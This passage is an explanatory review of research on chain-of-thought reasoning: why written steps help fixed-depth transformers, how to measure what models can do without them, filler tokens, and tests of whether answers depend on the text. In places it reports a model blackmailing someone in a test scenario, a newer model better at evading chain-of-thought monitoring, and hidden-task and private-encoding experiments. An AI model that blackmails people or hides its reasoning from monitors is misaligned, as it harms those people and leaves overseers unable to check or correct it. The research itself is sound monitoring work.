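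He and colleagues found a similar gap for models that don't write. One of their tasks used a solvable group of 60 rearrangements, so a shallow circuit can get every answer right. Their four-layer models, trained to answer without a chain of thought, got only a quarter of the answers right on lists of 128 rearrangements. The models had learned only the part of the task in which order doesn't matter and were guessing the rest. A model may therefore need to write out steps even for a task that it could, in theory, do without writing.

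The proofs also don't show whether a given model needs to write out steps for 20 swaps or only for 2,000. They describe what happens as the input grows without limit, whereas a real model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length.

The most important gap for someone reading a chain of thought is that the proofs don't require the text to be readable or complete. As with the Catalan numbers, a model tracking the cups could skip every second row, or use a private symbol for each order, and still have what its later steps need. If a list is too long for one pass and the model still reliably gets it right, information about the cups must have passed through the text, but the theorem doesn't establish its form.

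Skipping steps also makes the text harder to check. A reader can check a row in the table using only the row above and one swap. He and colleagues argue that an automated checker that reads a chain in a single pass can check it if each step follows from a few earlier ones by a small amount of work. If the model skips a hundred rows, the checker has to work them out itself, and it may not have enough layers to do that.

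Skipping steps may be hard for models in practice. In experiments by He and colleagues, small models trained to write only every $k$-th intermediate result all did no better than guessing, while models that wrote every result got every answer right. This failure is better evidence about what the models could learn from that training than about what their layers could compute, because the theory allows a single pass to combine two rearrangements. The researchers present it as evidence that the chain has to grow with the input, but a chain half as long still grows with the input.

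### Tests on trained models

The long-addition results of Nye and colleagues are consistent with the fixed-depth argument but don't prove it. Training on scratchpads also gives the model more to learn from, because the text contains all the intermediate results as well as the answer. The improvement might come from this additional training information rather than from the extra steps the model writes when answering.

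Li and colleagues ran an experiment to separate these explanations. They trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Some models wrote out the intermediate results, while others had the same results as training targets but could not write them down and use them. Only the models that wrote solved the task well. The others mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing at random from five numbers. Adding numbers on a seven-hour clock is easier to do in parallel, and models with few layers did well on it from the training targets alone, as long as the lists were fairly short.

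He and colleagues used the same kind of training, giving the models the correct running result at every position, and measured the longest stretch of the list that each model could follow in a single pass without writing. The limit was about 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. These limits are well above the number of layers, so the models can't have been handling one rearrangement per layer. For the two- and four-layer models, the limit stayed about the same however long the list was. Models that wrote out the running result got every answer right at all lengths tested, up to 128.

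These experiments support the fixed-depth argument well, because the models were small, the tasks were artificial and the researchers could vary the number of layers. The evidence from large models is harder to interpret. He and colleagues gave several open-weight Qwen3 models the same problem in words, asking which way an object would face after a series of rotations. With its full chain of thought, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain of thought, no model was right more than 3% of the time for any number of rotations tested.

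The models probably failed at four rotations because they had never learned to do this unfamiliar task in a single pass, and writing let them break it into lookups they could already do. The researchers treat this as a case of their theorem, but a lack of layers can't be the main reason for the failure. A two-layer model trained for the task could follow about eight rearrangements, and Qwen3-32B has far more layers. The Qwen3 models also did just as badly on two solvable groups, for which shallow methods exist. As Boman points out, a model's failure at a task doesn't show that its design makes the task impossible.

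There is also some evidence about how trained models use their notes. Pan and colleagues describe a study that found *iteration heads*, parts of the attention mechanism that read the tokens the model has just written to carry an interim result forward. For example, a model that has written "Step 4" uses that text to produce "Step 5", and the cup table needs the same kind of lookup.

### Where writing helps on ordinary tasks

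If written steps help mainly by letting a model perform more operations in sequence, they should help most on problems with many dependent steps and least on questions that only require knowing a fact. Sprague and colleagues (2024) found roughly this in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which covers published comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers and new experiments on 20 datasets with 14 models. Chain of thought gave large gains mainly on mathematics and logic, and much smaller ones on other kinds of task.

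In their tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects, models did almost equally well with and without a chain of thought, except when the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. An equals sign is a crude marker, but it tends to indicate that a question involves calculation or symbolic work.

Sprague and colleagues also found that much of the gain came from carrying out symbolic steps. A symbolic solver, a conventional program that applies formal rules exactly, did that part better than the models did. For example, a few lines of code can track the cups through a million swaps without a mistake.

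The fixed-depth argument doesn't explain all of these results. Pan and colleagues report that writing a chain of thought made models less accurate on some puzzles that people also do worse on when they think too much. Writing doesn't remove layers, so the drop in accuracy must have another cause, such as the model building on a plausible but wrong step. The Qwen3 results suggest that gains can have other causes too. A model that does better when it writes may have needed the extra operations, or it may only have needed to break an unfamiliar problem into familiar pieces.

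The study by Sprague and colleagues is also about prompting, and it appeared before reasoning models were common. The broad pattern of its results fits the theory, but we can't infer from its scores which tasks a current model can do without writing out steps.

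## Measuring what a model can do without written steps

An experimenter can test whether a model needs a chain of thought for a task by making it answer immediately, without writing one. The experimenter asks each question many times, because sampled answers can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The resulting score is the model's no-CoT performance. The experimenter then asks the same questions with written steps allowed. The model needed the steps if it scores well with them but no better than guessing without them, and didn't need them if the two scores are about equal.

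### Making a model answer at once

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, Subramani ran the first half of this comparison on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them questions that chain several facts together, and told the models to give the final answer on their first token. Each model got every prompt at least 20 times, and a couple of prompts 50 times. OpenAI's API reported zero reasoning tokens for every response.

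Four of the questions end with the same steps. The model must identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The easiest version gives the city, and each harder version adds one more step.

| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
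| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The gap between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the drop to 20% is too large to explain that way. Subramani concludes that Astra can manage four or five links even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol only two or three. Neither model ever decoded a message when the prompt gave only one example of the cipher. Subramani says the study was not very systematic. It also had no condition with written steps, so it measures what each model can do without them but not how much they would help.

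Besides instructing a model to answer immediately, a tester can show it examples or write the start of its response. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave each model ten few-shot examples, each a question followed directly by its answer, to teach it the format. Where the service allowed it, they also wrote "Answer:" at the start of the model's response, so that the next token had to begin the answer. Three of their 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, don't accept a prefilled response. With those models, a tester has to rely on the instruction and the examples, then check that the model answered immediately.

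### Scores that mislead

A low score may come from a poor prompt. In one test by Baherwani and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers correctly about 91% of the time without a chain of thought. When the researchers put a list of words, such as animal names, before the answer, its accuracy fell almost to zero. The model had switched from short answers to long outputs, so the new score was a poor measure of its arithmetic. A tester should try several prompts before concluding that a model can't do something.

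The opposite mistake is to let the model reason in its answer. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) gives an example from HMMT, a mathematics competition. With its reasoning setting off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 39.4% of the problems. When the setting was still off but the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in the visible response, it solved 60.6%. A tester who checked only the count of hidden reasoning tokens would have concluded that the model solved 60.6% without written steps. Limiting the answer to a word or a number avoids this.

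Guessing inflates scores on multiple-choice questions. If blind guessing is right with probability $g$ and the model is right with probability $p$, the usual correction is

$$c = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

With four options, correcting for guessing turns a score of 40% into 20%. The tester also needs many versions of each question, with the right answer in different positions, because a model that always picks the first option will score 100% on repeats of a question whose first option is right.

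A model may also have seen the problem in training and remember the answer. Subramani at first suspected this of Astra, which seemed to instantly solve competition problems that take people half an hour, and wrote new questions partly for that reason. Astra's success on the new questions made Subramani much less suspicious, and it shows that Astra can link facts in combinations it is unlikely to have seen. Astra may still have seen the competition problems in training, so its scores on them could reflect remembered answers.

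### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Researchers can give a model more room to compute without letting it write anything informative. They put *filler tokens*, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so a reader can't learn from it how the model solved a particular one.

In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 to produce filler text such as "a b c d e" before solving a problem, and found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024) then showed that researchers could train models to use filler. On certain tasks that split into independent parts, a row of dots could replace a chain of thought. Pfau and colleagues warned that larger models might learn to use filler, even though the commercial models of the time could not.

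By December 2025, according to Baherwani and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had found that recent models did better at mathematics without a chain of thought when he added filler tokens or repeated the question. The models needed no special training to benefit. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* reports that filler also greatly improved the most capable models' scores on questions that chain facts together, and that repeating the problem several times worked about as well.

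Baherwani and colleagues found that the benefit of filler text varies widely between models. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained about 7 points on multiplication and nothing on the nested arithmetic, and GLM-5 made no significant gain on either. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest increase, from 61.7% to 91.7% on the nested arithmetic, but this result is one of the least reliable because the model had to write the filler itself, and the responses in which a model does this properly may not be comparable with the rest.

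The choice of filler matters too. Random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt had no examples, but better when it had ten. Baherwani and colleagues also trained this model to try to strengthen the effect, but no benefit lasted when they tested it.

GPT-6 Astra can benefit from a lot of filler. In tests for *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, it solved 77.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems without filler. Adding ten counting numbers as filler raised its score by about 2 points, 100 raised it by 9.5, and 500 by 12.4, while 1,000 did no better than 500. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, however, ten numbers lowered its score by 14 points.

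### Why filler adds width but not depth

Suppose a question lists twelve numbers and asks whether any three add up to zero. There are 220 possible trios, and checking one doesn't require the result of checking another. Every filler token gives the model another position at which all its layers run. Different positions could therefore check different trios, and the position that produces the answer could collect the results.

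Filler does not help in the same way when each step needs the result of the one before. A written step can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, but a filler token cannot, because it is the same whatever the model has computed. Attention can still pass results from one filler position to a later one, but each pass moves them up a layer. For the five cups, filler might let a model merge more pairs of swaps at the same time, but it does not allow more rounds of merging.

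Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* makes this distinction measurable, building on earlier work at Google DeepMind. The *opaque serial depth* of a computation is the length of the longest path through it that doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as a chain-of-thought token. Extra filler positions barely change this length, but recurrent depth increases it because activations go through some layers more than once.

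A higher score with filler doesn't prove that the model used it this way. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen3-235B's activations. When the model had to count the variables in a piece of code, a simple classifier could read the right answer from the activations more accurately with a filler that helped the model a lot than with one that helped it a little, or with none. This fits the idea that the model works on the question at the filler positions. But on multiplication without examples, filler still helped when the researchers stopped it from drawing on the question or anything else before it, so the model can't have been working on the question at those positions. The extra tokens may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

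Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could help with a task that the visible text doesn't reveal. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products that the model answered with "N/A" from 33.5% to 44.5%, without making its other multiplications less accurate. Filler brought no significant gain in two harder conditions. The researchers say they demonstrated a capability in an artificial setting, and don't claim that filler would get past a monitor in practice.

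### How long a problem can be

Researchers often express no-CoT performance as a length of time. They estimate how long people take over each problem, then fit a curve to the model's success rate:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,(\ln t - \ln h)$$

Here $p$ is the success rate corrected for guessing, $t$ is the time a human takes to solve the problem, and $a$ is a negative number that sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is $h$, the value of $t$ at which $p$ is 50%. The horizon measures human time, so a model with a horizon of 20 minutes may answer in a second.

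*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applies this method to 37 sets of problems. The mathematics set, labelled "ryan_math" and apparently Greenblatt's, has 897 problems. Without written steps, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of them and Astra solved 77%. The best-fitting curve for this set alone gives Astra a horizon of 15 minutes. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the problems gives a median of 24 minutes, with a 95% range of 17 to 41 minutes.

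The estimate across all kinds of task is much less certain. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets, and there were too few long problems to show where it starts to fail. On the 31 sets with short answers, the curve was so flat ($a = -0.276$) that it crosses 80% at one minute and 50% at two and a half hours. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. That brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The same kind of estimate for GPT-5.5, without imaginary problems, was 3 minutes, with a range of under one minute to 62 minutes.

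A commenter on the post objected to the imaginary problems, arguing that Astra might well solve half of the real problems that take people two to four hours. On this view, the data support only a horizon above 8 minutes, if Astra has a well-defined horizon at all. The objection seems right about the upper end, which depends heavily on how many imaginary sets the researchers add. With one set instead of ten, the estimate is over an hour. The direct comparison with GPT-5.5 doesn't depend on the imaginary sets. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 sets, with a median gain of 12 percentage points.

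A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Among the sets that gave a usable estimate, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds, for KenKen number puzzles, to 2.6 hours, for spotting sabotage in records of another model's actions. Subramani thinks the questions Astra often failed would take people who know the relevant facts less than two minutes. Human time is a poor guide to how many dependent steps a problem takes, so a horizon from mathematics doesn't show whether Astra can plan something for 20 minutes without writing.

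Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes an independent test of Astra and other companies' models in which Astra's odds of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that Astra succeeds 8.6 times as often. Astra would succeed about 49% of the time if Fable 5.1 succeeded 10% of the time, and about 90% if Fable 5.1 succeeded 50%. The newsletter does not name the testers or the tasks or give a margin of error, so the figure is weak evidence for anything beyond Astra's lead.

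These results are for GPT-6 Astra and may not hold for its successor. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the newer models, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Those tests don't measure how well the model performs without written steps, because a model can evade a monitor by changing what it writes as well as by writing less.

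### Sorting tasks by their need for steps

The counts in this table are invented. An older model and a newer one each attempt 50 versions of four tasks, first answering immediately and then using written steps.

| Task | Older model, at once | Older model, with steps | Newer model, at once | Newer model, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two three-digit numbers | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | 17 | 48 | 47 | 49 |
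| Say whether a timetable allows a certain journey (yes or no) | 26 | 47 | 38 | 49 |
| Give the order of five cups after 40 swaps | 0 | 46 | 1 | 49 |

Both models can do the addition without written steps. Steps help the older model with multiplication, though it sometimes gets the answer right without them. The newer model shows little benefit, since its scores without and with steps, 47 and 49 out of 50, are too close to tell apart.

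The older model's 52% on the timetable question is close to what guessing would get, about 25 of 50. Corrected for guessing, its score is 4%, so it needs the written steps. The newer model's 76% becomes 52%, so it can do part of the task without written steps, and steps help with the rest.

Both models seem to need steps for the cups. A guess has one chance in 120 of being right, so a single success in 50 attempts could be luck. Zero successes don't prove that the older model can never do it, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 50 attempts about once in 13 runs. Before concluding that either model needs the steps, the tester should try other prompts, repeated questions and filler. If a model had also failed with steps, the comparison wouldn't show whether it needed them.

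Two of the four tasks change category between the older and the newer model. Whether a task needs written steps therefore depends on both the task and the model, so a tester has to measure it again for each new model. The need has been shrinking. Without written steps, GPT-5.5 solved 1% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an abstract-reasoning set, and GPT-6 Astra solved 55%. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that OpenAI found the same trend across its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

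A high no-CoT score shows that a model can answer without written steps. It may still use those steps when it writes them, just as someone who can add 48 and 75 in their head may do the sum on paper and copy the total.

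## Testing whether the answer depends on the text

An experimenter can test whether a model uses the steps it writes by altering the text and letting the model answer again. If the answer changes, it causally depended on the altered part. An unchanged answer can have several explanations.

### Four ways to alter a chain of thought

Many current tests go back to four described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran them on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collecting 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains were short by today's standards, mostly three to six sentences.

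*Cutting the text short.* The researchers cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what remained. If this answer differs from the original, the model had not reached its final answer by that point. If it is the same, the missing sentences did not change the answer, though they may still be accurate.

In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the first model's reasoning to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. With the 24 changed to 20, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. A changed answer shows that the model used the altered sentence. If the answer stays the same, the model may have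 ignored the sentence or corrected the mistake.

In the paraphrasing test, a model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the chain. If the original wording carried information in a private code, for instance in the choice of synonyms or punctuation, rewording should destroy the code and accuracy should fall. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, which is good evidence against such a code in this model. The test would not have detected a code that survives rewording, such as one based on the order in which facts appear.

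The researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with rows of dots to test whether the model needed the content of the reasoning or only the extra tokens. The dots did not improve its performance. Some recent models do benefit from such filler, so testers have to repeat this check for each model.

For the first two tests, the researchers calculated a score that is 0 if the altered text always leads to the original answer, and rises as the answer changes more often.

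| Questions | Score, text cut short | Score, mistake inserted | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
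| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing a chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. On the logic questions, writing raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on the text more than they did on any other set except algebra. A chain of thought can therefore change many answers while barely improving accuracy, and a tester who only compares accuracy with and without written steps would miss those changes.

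### Harder tasks and planted errors

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined why the spread is so wide. If a tester shows the model an altered chain and asks for the final answer in a separate turn, the model can work out the answer again from the question. To prevent this, they altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue in the same response. They used only questions that the model had first answered correctly in at least three steps. On grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

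The table shows how often three small open-weight models followed the planted error to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B, accuracy before the change | Gemma-2-9B, followed the error | Llama-3.1-8B, followed the error | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

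Gemma and Llama followed more errors on the sets that were harder for them. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, followed few errors on any set. Jia and Mu suggest that this training gave it a habit of checking. But they kept only its longer chains, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

The comparison between sets is flawed because the errors in GSM8K were changed numbers, while those in the other two sets were false claims. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations on Gemma. False claims on GSM8K misled it only 6.5% of the time, so the low figure for GSM8K doesn't come from the type of error. Changed numbers misled it 64.5% of the time on BBH's multi-step arithmetic. In a statistical model, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. These shares understate the importance of error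 type, since false claims on the same arithmetic problems misled Gemma only 18.6% of the time.

Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for the role of difficulty, because all 29 subjects tested had the same format and the same types of error. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% of those in "global facts".

The labels also need some caution. A program and a language model sorted the responses, and two people then checked 500 of them. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, they found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the order stays the same but the gap between MMLU and BBH shrinks. The study doesn't show how often the models silently ignored an error rather than openly correcting it, because the silent share went from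 4% to 89% depending on how the researchers worded the judging model's instructions.

"Difficulty" here means how often a model gets the questions wrong, not how many steps they take. Questions about global facts mostly require recall, so a model that follows a false claim about one may lack the information to contradict it. In the five-cups problem, the model needs the text to carry a result forward. The answer depends on the text in both cases, but the model uses the text as working notes only in the five-cups problem.

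Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the text carries no signal for someone monitoring the model. This conclusion is stronger than their results support. If a model works out 12 × 3 in a single pass and writes 36, the text accurately reports the intermediate result, even if replacing the 36 with 37 would not have changed the model's answer. Jia and Mu acknowledge elsewhere that the text may describe the model's computation accurately even when planted errors don't affect the answer.

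### Do larger models depend on the text less?

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by measuring how often each gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. They suggested that someone who needs faithful reasoning might be better off with a smaller model.

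Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models and found two problems with the measure. Small models often favour one letter whatever the question is. A model that nearly always picks A will give the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and will look as if it doesn't need the text. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the options and checking how often the model still chose the same letter:

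$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{share of answers that are the same with and without a chain of thought}}{\text{share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled}}$$

Suppose two models both give the same answer 80% of the time. One picks the same letter in 80% of the shuffled questions, so its score is 1, and its apparent indifference to the text is just a preference for certain letters. The other follows the content of the options. With four options, it will pick the same letter only about 25% of the time, which gives it a score of 3.2. After this correction, many small models no longer looked indifferent to their text, but larger Llama 2 models still depended on it less than smaller ones.

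The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that the corrected score rose and fell with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation ($R^2 = 0.74$). Some of this correlation is unavoidable. The 175-billion-parameter model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right both with and without a chain of thought, so its two answers had to agree at least 92% of the time. The measure can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that reasons well but would have known the answer anyway. Bentham and colleagues doubt that it measures faithfulness at all.

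Xin (October 2026) reports the opposite trend in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, which tested 25 open-weight models on a task much like the five cups, with four letters in four boxes and between 2 and 24 swaps. Suppose the boxes hold A B C D and the first swap gives B A C D. Xin replaces this row with another possible row, such as D A C B, and lets the model continue. If the next swap is between boxes 2 and 3, a model that uses the written row will answer D C A B, and a model that has tracked the boxes by itself will answer B C A D. Every consequence of the edit is known in advance, which is not true of ordinary questions.

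The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time, and those with 14 billion did so 97% to 100% of the time. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families showed the same rise. Without written steps, none of the more capable models did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different tests on different tasks. Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model would give the same answer without the text, mostly on questions that a large model can answer immediately. Xin tested whether the answer follows the text when the text is wrong, on problems that no model in the study could solve without writing. As models grow, they need the text for fewer questions, but they use it more consistently when they do need it. Xin expects dependence to fall on short problems too, since the largest post-trained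 Qwen3 model already solved 58% of the two-swap problems without writing.

Xin also claims that larger models depend on the text more even when accuracy is held equal, but the evidence for this is weaker. To hold accuracy equal, Xin kept only problems on which the model's own rows were correct up to the edit. But to count as following the edit, a model must also carry out every later swap correctly, and small models often get one wrong. When they failed, they almost never returned to the true order of the boxes. They mostly ended up with an order that fitted neither the edit nor the truth, or with no usable answer, as we would expect from models that depend on their notes and make mistakes with them. Accuracy may therefore confound this measure too, although in the opposite direction. The study also covers only one artificial task, models up to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with its long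 reasoning mode switched off.

### Which steps matter

Chains of thought from reasoning models run to hundreds of sentences, and someone tracing a mistake wants to know which ones affected the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested this by *resampling*. They deleted a sentence and everything after it, then had the model write the rest again 100 times. They did the same with the sentence left in place and compared the final answers. Because the model sometimes reworded the deleted sentence, they kept only the runs in which the replacement had a different meaning.

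If $p(a)$ is the share of runs that end in answer $a$ without the sentence, and $q(a)$ the share with it, then the sentence's importance is

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The sentence's importance is 0 if it makes no difference to how often each answer appears. If it raises one answer's share from 40% to 80% and lowers the only other answer's share from 60% to 20%, its importance is $0.4 \ln 0.5 + 0.6 \ln 3$, or about 0.38.

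The team applied this to 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten mathematics problems that it sometimes got right. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, mattered most. When the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, as in the test that cuts the text short, calculations mattered most. The two results are compatible, because a forced answer changes when the calculation that produces it is written, but the plan a few sentences earlier may have made that calculation almost certain to follow.

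The important steps are hard to spot by reading. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give an example from a geometry problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. At one point, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, but this had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. Later, it wrote that it might have made an error in the coordinates of point A. That check uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

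Du and colleagues measured each step's effect in this way, having the model finish the text 50 times from every point, and then asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered. Capable judges beat a simple baseline but scored well below the limit set by measurement noise. Extra training on this task helped a lot on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on chains that ended in a right one. Sentences that sounded like turning points often did not have a large effect. All the judges were language models, so the study doesn't show how well people would do.

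A model may need a step that scores low in these resampling studies. Resampling finds the points at which the outcome was still open, so it can miss a step that the model always writes. In the cup problem, a capable model that loses its fourth row will write the same row again, so resampling will rate every row as unimportant. Yet Xin's edits show that the answer depends on all of them.

Du and colleagues overlook this in one of their own conclusions. With reasoning mode on, a small Qwen3 model was already likely at the first step to reach the right answer in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. They conclude that more problems were effectively solved before the response began. But all of those runs included a full chain of thought, so the result may only mean that the model reliably solves such problems by writing.

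Another way to test a reasoning step is to change the model instead of the text. Tutek and colleagues (2025), whose work Xin cites, use further training to try to remove the information in a step from the model's weights, which is called *unlearning*. If the answer changes afterwards, the model was probably using that information, whether or not it needed to read it in the text. An unchanged answer is again ambiguous, because the model may have another way to reach it. Further training can also damage other things the model knows, so a changed answer is only informative if the model still performs normally on unrelated questions.

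### Dependence on the words and dependence on their meaning

A text can affect a model's answer even when its words are too scrambled to convey their ordinary meaning. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) scrambled chains of thought written by one model and gave them to the same model or another one, which had to choose the answer. In one set-up with 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9% with no chain of thought and 84.2% with an intact one. It was 83.5% with the sentences in random order, 69.6% with all the words in random order, and 78.3% when the researchers shuffled the words but kept groups of three neighbouring words together.

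Removing the sentences that announced the answer made almost no difference, so the model was not just looking up a stated conclusion. Text on the right topic was not enough either, since passages from Wikipedia brought almost no gain. Wang and Wei conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the words and short phrases in a chain of thought rather than the order of its argument.

This finding applies to a finished text. The model had its earlier steps in order while it wrote the chain, and most of the work was done before the researchers scrambled the text. Scrambled words also keep much of their meaning. A jumbled medical argument still contains the relevant disease and symptoms, and a knowledgeable person could probably guess the diagnosis from it too. Most of the questions were multiple choice, which makes guessing easier, and on open-ended mathematics the models sometimes needed longer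 unbroken pieces of text.

Training can weaken the link between the text and its ordinary meaning much further. Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning that was wrong or irrelevant to the problem, and the models still gave right answers. So a right answer is not evidence that the reasoning above it is right, or even about the same problem. But results from small models on artificial tasks are better evidence of what training can produce than of what a commercial model does, because a commercial model has already learned how words are ordinarily used, and learning a task from meaningless traces doesn't teach a model to treat them as meaningful.

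Xin's experiment directly tests whether the model uses the meaning of the text. An answer that merely changes after an edit depends on the text in some way, but when the answer is exactly what results from applying the remaining swaps to the false row, the model must have used "1:D" to mean that D is in box 1. The changed percentage in the television question provides the same kind of evidence, because the model went on to calculate 20% of 30%. On these tasks, at least, the models used what they had written in its ordinary sense.

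The same issue arises in real systems when text is hard to read. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was awkward for people to follow, but a passage in two languages may mean exactly what it appears to mean to someone who reads both. The paraphrasing test can check this. If an experimenter rewrites the passage in plain English and the model does as well with the new version, the original form carried nothing that the plain version lacks.

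Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to measure how much of a model's dependence the written argument accounts for. For each step $A_i$, they identify $\sigma(A_i)$, a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows, given the question $q$. They then calculate

$$I\big(A_i;\ \text{all other earlier steps} \mid q,\ \sigma(A_i)\big)$$

which is how much the rest of the text still helps to predict the step once the steps that support it are known. In the cup problem, each row follows from the row above and one swap. If the second row still helped to predict what the model writes in the sixth, the model would be using something that its argument doesn't show. Liu and colleagues found that answers with more of this hidden dependence were also more uncertain, but not consistently more likely to be wrong. Their measure probably picks up some harmless dependence as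 well. Earlier text helps to predict whether a model will write "x" or "the unknown number", for example, and that has no bearing on the argument.

### Edits that the model would not have written

Handwritten edits can understate how much the text affects what a model does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a test scenario where a model has the opportunity to blackmail someone. The researchers inserted sentences into the chain of thought that might discourage blackmail, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical objection. Sentences written by the researchers, by other models, or by the same model in a different context had little effect on how often the model blackmailed. The researchers then had the model itself produce many possible next sentences and picked out those that expressed doubt or an objection. These had much larger effects, and some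 kinds eliminated the blackmail entirely.

An experimenter who tries only handwritten sentences might therefore conclude that the model ignores its reasoning, when it only ignores reasoning unlike what it would write. The problem seems less serious for Xin's false rows. The models would not have written those either, but the largest models followed nearly all of them, perhaps because a false row looks just like a true one. Sampling from the model can't supply every edit a tester might want, because a model that tracks the boxes perfectly will never produce a wrong row.

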